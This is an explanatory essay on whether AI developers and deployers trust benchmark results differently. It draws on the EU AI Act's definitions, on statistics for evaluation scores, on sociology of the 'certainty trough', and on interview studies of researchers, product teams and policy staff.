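# How developers and deployers of AI systems differ in their trust in evaluation results

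## Who reads an evaluation result, and what does it mean to trust one?

Companies that build AI systems test them before release and publish the results. A typical result is the percentage of a fixed set of questions that the system answered correctly, or of tasks that it finished. Sometimes the result is a verdict, such as that a system can help someone break into computer networks. Many of the people who act on these results work in hospitals, banks, ministries and software firms. They had no part in producing the results and have to decide how much to trust them.

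It is hard to tell how much developers and deployers differ in their trust in evaluation results, because nobody appears to have shown both groups the same result and compared their responses. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys, experiments in which people learn a system's accuracy, field cases, and older research on people who make and use computer models. Much of it concerns only one group, so it matters who counts as a developer and who counts as a deployer.

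A developer is the organisation or team that builds a model and usually reports its scores. A deployer puts a system built by others into service and is responsible for its use. Users act on the system's output and may be inside or outside the deploying organisation.

The EU's AI Act uses terms that only partly match these. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. "Provider" is therefore wider than "developer". A software firm that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand is legally a provider, but it reads that model's benchmark scores as an outside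 customer.

One organisation can also fill all of these roles at once. A bank that trains a fraud detector for its own analysts is both developer and deployer, and its staff are the users. The Act allows for this, since "putting into service" includes supply for own use. An organisation's role depends on the system in question. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), from the law firm Steptoe, advises that an organisation has to work out its role separately for each system or model. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that under Article 25 a deployer can come to count as the provider of a high-risk system.

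### One score on its way to a user

OpenAI launched its flagship model in September 2026 with the post *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%, and Claude Opus 5, from the rival developer Anthropic, scored 70.2%.

OpenAI's staff made several choices that affected that number. They picked the benchmark, a subset of its tasks that work without internet access, and a scoring rule that gives partial credit. They ran the model in a research environment or through the company's API, where the instructions and tools can differ from those in the ChatGPT that customers use. They also chose to report the model's best result across several "effort" settings. OpenAI discloses all of this in labels and notes, but a reader who takes 72.6% to be the share of tasks that Astra finished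 has misread it, because the score includes partial credit.

Notes like these are easily lost when a figure is repeated elsewhere. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had set another Astra score beside an older model's without mentioning that the two came from different test set-ups.

Suppose an insurer wants software to fill out claim forms. Someone in procurement copies 72.6% into a file, next to the price and the rivals' numbers. That person decides whether a desktop benchmark counts as evidence about claim forms, and what else to ask the seller for. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mainly for the technical staff who run the tests, but it also asked for comments from business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical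 integrators as readers of evaluation reports. Advice on running a test does not always cover how to interpret the results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves interpretation out of its scope.

If the insurer buys Astra, an administrator there still has to enable it, because OpenAI left it switched off by default for enterprise customers. A claims handler then opens a form that Astra has completed. She may never have heard of OSWorld, but after some weeks of working with these forms she has a sense of how often they are wrong. This observed accuracy can differ a good deal from the stated accuracy in the procurement file.

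### The test behind the number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that also requires a community of researchers to adopt the test as a shared way of comparing methods. Benchmarks began as tests of computer hardware, which public bodies needed to compare vendors' products fairly before awarding contracts.

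A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do a given task, including a dangerous one, and developers often report the result as a verdict. OpenAI announced that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for grading dangerous capabilities. Along with this one-word verdict, the announcement reports benchmark scores and expert assessments of the model's hacking ability.

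The harness is everything around the model during a test, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, how their output is returned to it, and the budget it may spend. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a public benchmark that lists the same model at 52.1% under one harness and 57.8% under another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a wider gap, 45.9% against 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a software-engineering benchmark, and argues that a published score always belongs to the model and harness together. The effect can also be small. When *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models under three harness settings on long research tasks, the best score from three runs changed by at most 0.035 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the ranking never changed. A deployer who does not know which harness was used cannot tell whether a given score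 depends on it a lot or a little.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

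Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning through word problems. A model gets a point only if its answer exactly matches the right one, so it may reason well but lose the point for formatting. It may also reason badly but get the point because it has seen the problem before. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

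### Believing a result and acting on it

Psychologists who study automation distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Applied to an evaluation result, trust is the belief that the result is a good guide to what the system will do, and reliance is buying, launching or using the system because of that result.

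Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur alone. The claims handler may think little of Astra and use it all day because her employer has switched it on. Her manager may believe every figure in the launch post and still not buy Astra because of the price. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from a review of experiments that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI advice when they should. So a survey in which deployers say they are sceptical of benchmarks is weak evidence of what they buy. The review is limited evidence about procurement officers reading scores, because 20 of its 22 experiments tested novices, who accepted or rejected single pieces of advice.

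Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities. They illustrate its harm with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

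A reader's trust in an evaluation result is calibrated when it matches how well the result predicts performance in that reader's own use. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) applies the same standard to trust in systems, which should track capability under the conditions that users meet. An OpenAI engineer who wants to know whether Astra operates a computer better than its predecessor did in the same set-up has good reason to rely on the 72.6%. The insurer has weaker grounds, because it uses old claims software and its own settings. Both may therefore be calibrated even if the engineer trusts the figure more, so a gap in trust between developers and deployers doesn't by itself show that anyone is mistaken. Showing overtrust or undertrust requires knowing how the system performs where the reader wants to use it.

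People who trust or doubt a result may also have different things in mind. A buyer may reasonably doubt that a second run would reproduce the number. *evalci* (2026) points out that the same model, tested twice, can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Another buyer may doubt the tester. In the OSWorld comparison, OpenAI ran its own models, while the Claude figures come from the benchmark's authors. A third may accept the number and the tester but think the test has little to do with insurance claims. A fourth may ignore the score and trust the system because it has worked well for a year. Someone who says "I don't trust benchmarks" could mean any of these things, and the remedies are different. Neither error bars nor an independent rerun of the same test would help the buyer who finds the test irrelevant.

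### Better than the other model, or good enough?

People use a score in two ways. In a relative reading, they use it to judge whether one model is better than another. In an absolute reading, they use it to judge whether a model is good enough, or safe enough, for some purpose. Hardy and colleagues found both in their interviews with practitioners. The AI Act defines "performance" in the absolute sense, as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

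Suppose a company wants a model to answer its employees' questions about pensions and leave, and a candidate gets 82% of 200 benchmark questions right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different. For answers that are simply right or wrong it is

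√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.3 points, from roughly 77% to 87%.

In the relative reading, the buyer compares the model with a rival that gets 78% of the same questions right. If the buyer treats the two scores as separate experiments, the standard error of the difference is about 4.0 points. The 4-point lead then has an interval of plus or minus 7.8 points, so the rival could easily be the better model. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which cancels out the shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error falls to about 2.8 points and the interval to plus or minus 5.5. That interval still includes zero, and it would take nearly 400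 questions for the same lead to exclude it.

The paired calculation requires the results for each question, or at least the standard errors and the correlation, and developers seldom publish them. OpenAI's tables for Astra contain none of these, so a reader cannot tell whether Astra's 2.4-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld is more than noise. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

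Anyone comparing two models also has to choose which questions the comparison should cover. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone keeping a leaderboard may need only benchmark accuracy, but the company with the pension questions needs at least generalized accuracy, because its employees will not be asking the benchmark's 200 questions.

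Whether to launch is a separate decision, and the rival's 78% doesn't help with it. If management wants at least 80% of answers to be right, the model may or may not qualify, because the interval runs from 77% to 87%. With 5,000 questions and the same score, the margin would shrink to about one point, which would put the whole interval above 80%. But the interval accounts only for chance in the selection of similar questions. It does not widen if employees phrase things differently from the benchmark, or if the company's own harness drops half of the pension rules from the prompt.

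Even if the questions match perfectly, a score of 82% means about 180 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, or between 127 and 233 if the interval is accurate. Management still has to find out which answers are wrong, because the score counts every error equally. A wrong date for the office closure is a nuisance, but a wrong answer about a pension transfer may be impossible to undo. The company also has to know whether anyone will check an answer before an employee acts on it, which depends on the company rather than the model.

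## Do the people who build a model trust it more than those who use it?

A developer's staff choose the test, watch it run and see failures that the launch post leaves out. It isn't obvious whether this should make them trust the score more or less than an outsider does. Sociologists have asked the same question about missiles and climate models, and most of the evidence comes from such technologies rather than today's AI.

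People who build a model might be expected to trust it less than its users do, because they know its faults. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them". She and thousands of other scientists still depend on models to project the future climate, and they keep checking them against observations. In Lee and See's terms, she relies heavily on the models even though her trust in them is guarded.

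One might instead expect a model's makers to trust it more than its users do. The makers have given years to it, their reputations depend on it, and they can explain away a bad result more easily than an outsider can. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) considers a common-sense version of this view too simple. In that version, the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it, and the people who know nothing about it are afraid.

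### The certainty trough

Sociologist Donald MacKenzie's alternative comes from a history of nuclear missile guidance. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) examines how people came to believe that a missile had a certain accuracy, usually given as the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads should land. Nobody could measure this under wartime conditions. The United States fired its test missiles across the Pacific, not over the Arctic at Soviet targets, so engineers had to calculate the wartime figure from the test flights, using models of the errors in the guidance system and of the earth's gravity along a route that no missile had flown. Treating a benchmark score as a forecast of how a model will do in an insurance office involves a similar step.

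MacKenzie found that confidence in the accuracy figures did not simply rise or fall with distance from the people who produce the knowledge. He drew the pattern as a curve of uncertainty against that distance.

On MacKenzie's curve, uncertainty is fairly high among the engineers and analysts who produced the figures, because they knew how much judgement the calculation took. It is lowest, in the "trough", among people who were committed to the missile programme and used the figures but had not produced them. It is highest among people who were alienated from the programme or committed to a rival technology, such as supporters of bomber aircraft. They had good reason to look for weaknesses and no reason to trust the programme's claims.

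Myanna Lahsen, who tested the idea of the trough on climate modellers in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), points out that it also includes the claim that makers are the best judges of how accurate their technology is. But makers may have more doubts than users do and still be wrong about where the faults lie. For anyone who wants calibrated trust, how well makers judge accuracy matters more than how their level of doubt compares with that of users.

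The sociologist Harry Collins has a related idea, which he calls "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that the further someone is from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks. He describes science as a craft, full of skills and choices that people outside the laboratory never see. Distance in time has the same effect, since historians who go back to classic experiments rarely find them as clean as they now seem. Collins also thinks statistical analysis looks misleadingly exact. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld looks that way when it appears without its notes.

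Collins says outsiders can be very certain, by which he means confident in their own opinions. MacKenzie puts them at the top of the uncertainty scale, but his curve shows how much they doubt the accuracy figure. Both descriptions fit a bomber supporter who distrusts that figure because he is sure that the missiles will miss. Collins and MacKenzie agree that makers tend to be more hesitant than the people who use their results.

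### Climate modellers and the meteorologists nearby

Lahsen studied general circulation models, which scientists use to project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. She observed climate modellers at work, and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She criticised the trough partly because she could not easily sort these people into makers and users, since many groups in different places contribute to a climate model. A scientist who writes the code for clouds may run it with an ocean component from another laboratory, which makes that scientist a maker of one part of the model and a user of the other.

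It is similarly hard to say who is "the maker" of an AI evaluation result, such as Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld. OpenAI built Astra but not OSWorld, so its staff know the model from the inside and the test partly from the outside. The people who built OSWorld are in the reverse position.

Lahsen also challenged the claim that the people who build a model are the best judges of it. Her article includes complaints from scientists at NCAR, the American atmospheric research centre, who used the models or wanted to. Most had trained as weather analysts and wanted a chance to validate the models. In a passage reproduced in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), they accused the modellers of a "fortress mentality", and one said that outside ideas could not get in. Lahsen took this to suggest that people further from a model's development sometimes know about limitations that the modellers are unwilling,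 and perhaps unable, to face.

This claim is cautious, and the evidence for it is modest. The people complaining wanted more access than they had, which may have affected what they said. Lahsen also reports that some modellers joked about a "dream button" for blowing up a satellite whose data disagreed with their model. She thinks the joke may show that they recognised their own tendency to side with the model. The modeller Isaac Held, commenting under the post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling, wrote that some of his colleagues oversell their work and others are too critical of it, but most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations.

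The meteorologists don't fit MacKenzie's curve well. As close users of the models, they should have been in the trough, where doubt is lowest, but they had plenty of doubts. They don't seem to match his alienated critics either, because they wanted to test the models rather than replace them. Their knowledge of the weather probably helped them spot problems. Someone who could not have written the model's code might still notice that it produced storms in the wrong place.

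Model builders differ in how much they trust their models, and one builder's trust can change a good deal. In *Should I trust that model?*, Val Snow, who models farmland in New Zealand, writes that her confidence in models she has helped to develop, or uses as an expert, can swing widely over time. Test statistics affect it very little, although she thinks such testing is necessary. She cares more about who wrote the software, how open the process was, and how often the model surprises her when she changes its inputs. Surprises that turn out to make sense raise her trust. When one makes no sense, she wants to know whether the error will affect the outputs that matter. Her reasons for confidence mostly become tacit over time, so she struggles to explain them to anyone else. If other builders are like Snow, a developer could publish all its test results and still leave out much of what its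 engineers base their trust on.

People with similar technical skill can also differ in how much they trust a model. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) showed food price forecasts to four people with similar experience in predictive modelling, without telling them how the model worked. Two trusted the model and two did not. One of the doubters said he needed to know how it had been developed, while one of those who trusted it assumed that the developers were competent. Four people are too few to generalize from. The researchers also used the model only for illustration, and it was just a simple curve extended five years into the future, so the doubters may have been better calibrated.

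### Clinicians who use models and clinicians who don't

In a larger study from medicine, *Mapping the use of computational modelling and simulation in clinics*, Lesage, Van Oudheusden and colleagues (2023) surveyed 163 clinicians about computer models that help doctors plan operations or study disease, including machine learning and physics-based simulations. They counted clinicians as users if they had already applied at least one of these methods in practice.

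The survey compares people who use models with people who don't, but it does not compare either group with the people who build them. Of the 98 respondents who answered a question about grants for modelling research, 42 had received one, and some of those 42 may well have helped to build models.

Average trust was 6.61 out of 10, and Lesage and colleagues found no significant difference between users and nonusers. This doesn't show that the two groups trusted the models equally. The 147 answers had a standard deviation of 1.97. If about half came from users, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be roughly

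1.97 × √(2/73.5) ≈ 0.32,

which gives a 95% margin of about 0.6 points either way. The survey could easily have missed a real gap of half a point.

However, nonusers were more likely than users to say the models were accurate enough for clinical work (p = 0.014). If the two groups held the same opinion, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14 times in 1,000. But the researchers compared the groups on a list of statements, and each added comparison made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

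The users in this survey were no more confident in the models than people who had never tried them, and they were less confident in the models' accuracy. This fits Collins's idea better than MacKenzie's claim that committed users are the most certain people. Clinicians who had barely heard of the field's main concepts still gave the models more than 5.5 out of 10 on average.

This is only weak evidence against the trough, though. Just over half of the respondents had used models to plan procedures, and about half of those had done so fewer than five times in the previous year, so many of the users were hardly committed. The nonusers weren't hostile critics either. Lesage and colleagues recruited partly through the newsletters and webinars of an institute that promotes such models, so doctors who dislike them had little reason to respond.

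The survey also asked clinicians what evidence they would need to trust a model's results. Positive personal experience was the most common answer, closely followed by successful simulated trials, whether retrospective or prospective. Only about a fifth of respondents chose regulatory approval. Clinicians who want to see for themselves that a model works may not be swayed much by someone else's accuracy figure, even a high one.

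### How trust falls and rises

Personal experience with models can also reduce trust in them. Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, interviewed 23 people from state and local health agencies in Montana, Utah and Washington, all with some experience of using disease models or forecasts to make decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic they had come across models with inaccurate or inconsistent predictions, some of them hastily adapted from tools for chronic conditions. The resulting scepticism outlasted the pandemic. One state employee said policymakers and health officials shouldn't trust forecasts very much yet, because the COVID forecasts still weren't very good.

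Better modelling might not help small counties, which have too few cases for a reliable forecast based on local data alone. Modellers can pool the data with those of neighbouring counties, but then the forecast no longer describes the individual county. A local epidemiologist could therefore believe every published accuracy figure for the pooled model and still have no reason to use it in their own county.

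These health workers also fit the trough poorly. They needed forecasts and had used them, but they had many doubts about them. MacKenzie's account could still hold if bad experiences had alienated them, moving them from the curve's lowest point to its highest, and that may have happened. But if every user who has doubts counts as alienated, no user could be evidence against the trough. A fair test would have to measure commitment separately from trust, for example by first recording whether an agency had paid for a model or publicly defended it, and then asking its staff what they thought of it. None of the studies here did this. Crouch and colleagues also did not ask about particular models, and they wanted to find out what users needed from a new disease forecasting centre, which probably encouraged people to talk about problems.

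In Australia, some health officials went from using models to helping make them. Freebairn, Atkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Decision makers' experience of participatory dynamic simulation modelling*, followed three projects in which researchers worked with officials and clinicians to build simulations of alcohol-related harm, childhood obesity and diabetes in pregnancy. Participants mapped the causes of a problem with string and sticky notes and decided which policies the model should include. The modellers later took them through the finished structure and showed how they had used these contributions.

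The participants said they trusted the model more after seeing how it was made, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such knowledge breeds doubt. One public health executive thought that without the workshops people "wouldn't trust it as much". Yet the participants also stressed the models' limitations and worried that people who had not taken part would mistake the outputs for reality. This is close to what MacKenzie says about makers and users.

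The participants described the models as tools for comparing strategies, and they seem to have trusted them for that purpose. They feared that outsiders would take the outputs as statements of what will happen. Helping to build a model may well make people trust its comparisons more and its raw numbers less. Someone who asks only "do you trust this model?" will get an answer that mixes these two kinds of trust.

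The participants may have trusted the model simply because they had become attached to it. They had given up a lot of time, felt that they partly owned the result and called it the fruit of their labour. Many had also joined because they already trusted someone on the project. Freebairn and colleagues interviewed seven people after the workshops and had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the participants' trust came from insight or attachment.

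### One forecasting model, two kinds of reader

Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, came closer to a direct comparison by showing the same test results to two kinds of reader. The model predicted monthly sales for a retailer's stores. The 75 participants were practitioners from the retailer, including data scientists and senior executives, and researchers from the University of Amsterdam. Everyone saw a plot of predicted against actual sales and a chart showing that 4% of the predictions had large errors.

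Lučić then gave 44 of the participants explanations of individual errors and gave the other 31 none. An explanation might show that a store's staff had contracts for 9,628 hours, but that the model gave reasonable predictions only for stores with roughly 4,100 to 6,600. The explanations helped people understand why the model made large errors, but had no detectable effect on whether they trusted it or would support its use.

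Among the 44, however, more of the researchers trusted the model and supported using it for forecasting, while most practitioners were neutral about trusting it. A larger share of practitioners also disagreed that its outputs were mostly reasonable. The groups were small, with about 23 practitioners and 21 researchers. Lučić compared initial attitudes only between people who received explanations and those who did not, so the gap between researchers and practitioners may have existed from the start.

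Lučić describes neither group as the model's makers, so the experiment can't show whether makers trust a model more than users do. But it does raise a problem for the trough, because the retailer's staff were less certain than the university researchers when they should have been more certain. The staff belonged to the organisation that would use the forecasts, which puts them nearer to the position of committed users. They also knew the business and might have had to work with bad forecasts, whereas a wrong prediction would not have affected the researchers.

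### Where an AI deployer stands

MacKenzie measured how far people were from the place where the knowledge is produced. The meteorologists, the county epidemiologists and the retailer's staff were all some way from that place, but they were close to the weather, the county or the shops. That closeness seems to matter at least as much. In these cases the people who had it were more doubtful, and in Lahsen's study they may have noticed something the makers had missed.

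An AI deployer is usually in the same position, knowing little about how the score was produced but a lot about the work the system has to do. It may take 72.6% at face value because it has never seen the harness. It may also notice within a week that the system confuses two kinds of policy number, which a test of general computer use would be unlikely to reveal. Whether it trusts the score more or less than OpenAI's engineers do depends partly on which of these happens first.

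The answer also depends on commitment, which changes. While the insurer is still comparing Astra with its rivals, it is neither committed to Astra nor opposed to it, so it has no obvious place on MacKenzie's curve. Once the contract is signed, the manager who chose Astra has a reason to believe the figures in the procurement file and defend them to colleagues, which would put him in the trough. A claims handler who had no say in the purchase and liked the old software may be closer to the bomber supporters. The insurer would then employ both the most certain people and the least certain.

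Developers are divided in a similar way. The engineers who ran OSWorld know how the score was produced. Their colleagues in sales are committed to Astra and use the score without having produced it, so MacKenzie would expect them to be about as certain of it as an enthusiastic customer.

The trough therefore doesn't imply that deployers trust evaluation results more than developers do. A better test would compare people who ran an evaluation with people who have staked something on its result, whichever company they work for, and follow both groups over time. The insurer's manager may be very sure of Astra in the month he signs the contract, but his confidence could fade. The health agencies had also wanted their forecasts to work, and they changed their minds when the predictions turned out badly.

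## How do researchers, product teams and policy staff read the same score?

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or had decided against using them. These interviews are direct evidence of how people treat benchmarks, while evidence from missiles, climate models and disease forecasts can only be suggestive. Eight of the participants worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. Most of the research group were PhD students or professors. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer, several engineers and a venture capitalist.

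These groups don't match the division between developers and deployers. One man in the product group tested models before his own company released them, which is a developer's work, while another tested models from outside providers. The interviews show how people in different kinds of work read scores, not how a seller and a customer read the same score.

Hardy and colleagues approached people with recognised expertise, asked them to recommend others, and posted invitations on LinkedIn and X. They took their categories from the transcripts instead of fixing them in advance, and sorted 521 passages under 85 codes. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were men, and only a few had given up on benchmarks. People who volunteer to discuss benchmarks for 45 minutes or more probably have stronger views on them than the average buyer.

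### Is a better score good enough?

Everyone in the study used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score was often all anyone needed. An AI team lead said journals and conferences won't publish a new method unless it beats the benchmark, and a PhD student said the goal in academia is to "just push the number higher".

Product and policy staff rarely found a better score enough to make a decision. One software developer had seen colleagues make small code changes because of a score, but had never seen a score lead anyone to launch a product or hold it back. A man who tested his company's models before release said he got "very nervous" when people called a model launchable based on a benchmark. A policy researcher wanted to know what a model can do in absolute terms, because a government can't work out how to respond to a model from how it compares with others.

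An AI engineer explained why a benchmark score is hard to interpret in absolute terms. Suppose several models score between 70% and 80% on a benchmark of legal work. A law firm could start using one now or wait until scores reach 95% or 99%. If human lawyers would score 60% on the same questions, the models are already doing very well, but the firm can't know that from a score published without a human baseline.

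Several participants had written their own tests. These were closer to the real work, but product and policy staff often found that even these tests weren't enough to base a decision on. The chief technology officer's company had no automated tests, because he thought the improvements that mattered were too subtle for them to detect.

Some participants didn't fit the split between research and the other two groups. A PhD student who worked on medical AI complained that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models perform in a clinic. Participants who built speech recognition systems were fairly happy with their benchmarks, though they still wanted people to try the system out. These benchmarks use the word error rate, which measures how often the system gets words wrong and is close to what a customer cares about. How well the test matches the job seems to affect trust at least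 as much as where the reader works.

The coding also makes the result less clear. Hardy and colleagues marked ten passages as describing a decision made directly from a benchmark result, 14 as describing a decision influenced by one, and two as describing a result that made no difference. These counts are of passages rather than people, and they don't separate research from product or policy. Only three passages concerned the decision to use a model for a particular purpose. Nobody observed the participants at work, and an engineer who sincerely says that scores never decide anything may still consider only the five highest-scoring models.

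### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

Hardy and colleagues found that a poor result was more likely to stop a model than a good result was to get it approved. When scores fell, developers looked for mistakes, undid recent changes and sometimes worked late to get a better version ready for release. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Even in these cases, "poor" usually meant worse than an earlier version or some other baseline.

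It makes sense to treat low and high scores differently, because a benchmark usually tests only some of the things a job requires. A model that can't fill in a simple form during a test will probably fail on an insurer's claims software too, but a model that can fill in the form may still fail there for reasons the test doesn't cover.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Say half of the models on offer are good enough for the insurer. Of the good ones, 95% reach the insurer's minimum score on a benchmark. Of the others, 60% reach it too, because the benchmark leaves out much of the work. The chance that a model is good enough, given that it passed, is

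(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

If it failed, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11.

A pass raises the insurer's confidence from 50% to only 61%, while a failure cuts it to 11%. The consequences of a mistake also give the insurer reason to weigh a failure more heavily than a pass. Rejecting a good model does the insurer little harm if another is nearly as good, but approving a bad one could mean months of wrong claims.

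All of this assumes that good models rarely fail, which isn't always true. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tested models on clinical cases that require a diagnosis based on a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, did badly at first. After some practice on the benchmark's cases, with almost no correct answers supplied, they were about as accurate as human doctors. They had scored low largely because they were unfamiliar with the task.

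If unfamiliarity made 30% of the good models fail the insurer's benchmark instead of 5%, a model that failed would still have a 43% chance of being good enough, so the insurer would learn very little from a failure. This matters most to a deployer that can train a model further on its own cases. A deployer that has to use the model as delivered can reasonably take the low score more seriously.

Hardy and colleagues explain the limited influence of benchmarks with a theory of why people adopt new technology. The theory has four factors: whether people expect the technology to help them do their job ("performance expectancy"), how easy it is to use, whether people who matter to them think they should use it, and whether they have the necessary support. Benchmarks did well on the last three. Participants generally found them easy to run, the software was available, and one PhD student said researchers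 use the well-known tests "because everyone uses them". But product and policy staff didn't expect to learn enough from benchmarks to make a decision, and performance expectancy is the most important factor in the theory.

This explanation is close to circular, since it nearly amounts to the claim that people don't rely on benchmarks because they don't find them useful enough. The theory better explains why developers publish scores. A company may report a score because its rivals do and its customers expect one, even if its own staff would never launch a product because of it. Publishing a score is therefore weak evidence that the developer trusts it.

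### Researchers choosing a model for themselves

The researchers in these interviews mostly talked about improving models. But when researchers choose models to use as tools, they read scores much more like product staff. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by benchmark score or by people's votes. They recruited five PhD students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by word of mouth. Three worked on language processing, and the rest on human-computer interaction, systems and privacy, or another field.

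Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on other people's recommendations, and one estimated that 90% of his or her model use began this way. The participants trusted their peers most, independent third parties less, and the companies selling the models least, because they thought those companies had too much to gain from a good result. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before they tried it. The interviews don't show where the peers' opinions came from, so some recommendations may have started with a leaderboard.

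All eight researchers preferred rankings based on human votes to rankings based on fixed tests. They liked that the votes were on answers to real users' prompts, and one had no idea what a difference between 68% and 72% meant on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Still, five raised the possibility of manipulated votes, and one cited Meta's testing of many private versions of Llama 4 on a voting site. A vote also only shows which answer somebody liked more, so the top-ranked model could still be unfit for the job. The researchers had chosen a comparison that was easier to understand but no closer to an absolute measure.

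Sadeghi and colleagues call their main finding a paradox, because all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them. Participants treated the rankings as "weak priors", meaning starting guesses that other evidence could easily overturn. One said a ranking helped to "limit my search space". This is understandable, because someone with 50 models to choose from has to begin somewhere, and an unreliable ranking may be good enough to cut the list to five.

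The evidence that all eight participants behaved like this is weaker than it sounds. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one of those five reported never having checked a ranking. In the study's coding, only three participants described using a leaderboard to narrow their options, and six showed the mixture of scepticism and use. The interviewer also showed everyone examples of leaderboards. If participants didn't know that small changes to the data can reverse a ranking, he explained this and asked whether it changed their view, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interview. One researcher, who knew some of the participants, did all the interviewing and coding.

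Even so, the study helps explain why academics in the earlier interviews seemed to accept benchmarks more readily than product teams did. All three language researchers at Waterloo were sceptical of the rankings, but they needed scores to get papers published. They said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best existing models. When they wanted a model that worked, they asked a colleague or tried it themselves. The same person can treat a score as decisive in one task and as a rough hint in another, so it may be a mistake to ask how much "researchers" trust benchmarks. The two studies covered only 27 people, all in North America, which is too few to show how common either habit is. Larger surveys of deployers' practice are a better guide to that.

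### A compass or a certificate?

Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the 2024 interview study, thinks the dispute over benchmarks persists because the two sides want different things from a score. In his August 2026 essay, *Compass and certificate*, a machine-learning researcher defends benchmarks because they have guided a decade of progress, and a policy researcher attacks them because a high score doesn't show that a system is ready for the real world. Koyejo thinks both are right. The machine-learning researcher is defending the use of scores as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, while the policy researcher is attacking their use as a certificate, which has to justify letting people use the system.

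He sorts uses of a score by who acts on it and how they read it:

| Who acts on the score | Read as a direction | Read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the model | Is this version better than the last one? | Does it pass our own test for release? |
| Someone outside the team | Which model ranks highest? | Is it good enough, or safe enough, to allow? |

Teams building a system usually want a score to show whether it is improving, while outsiders usually need to know whether it performs well enough for their purpose. Problems arise when someone uses a score that was produced for a different purpose without gathering new evidence. The insurer would make this mistake if it took the 72.6% on OSWorld as proof that Astra can process claims. It would make a similar mistake if it approved Astra simply because Astra came first.

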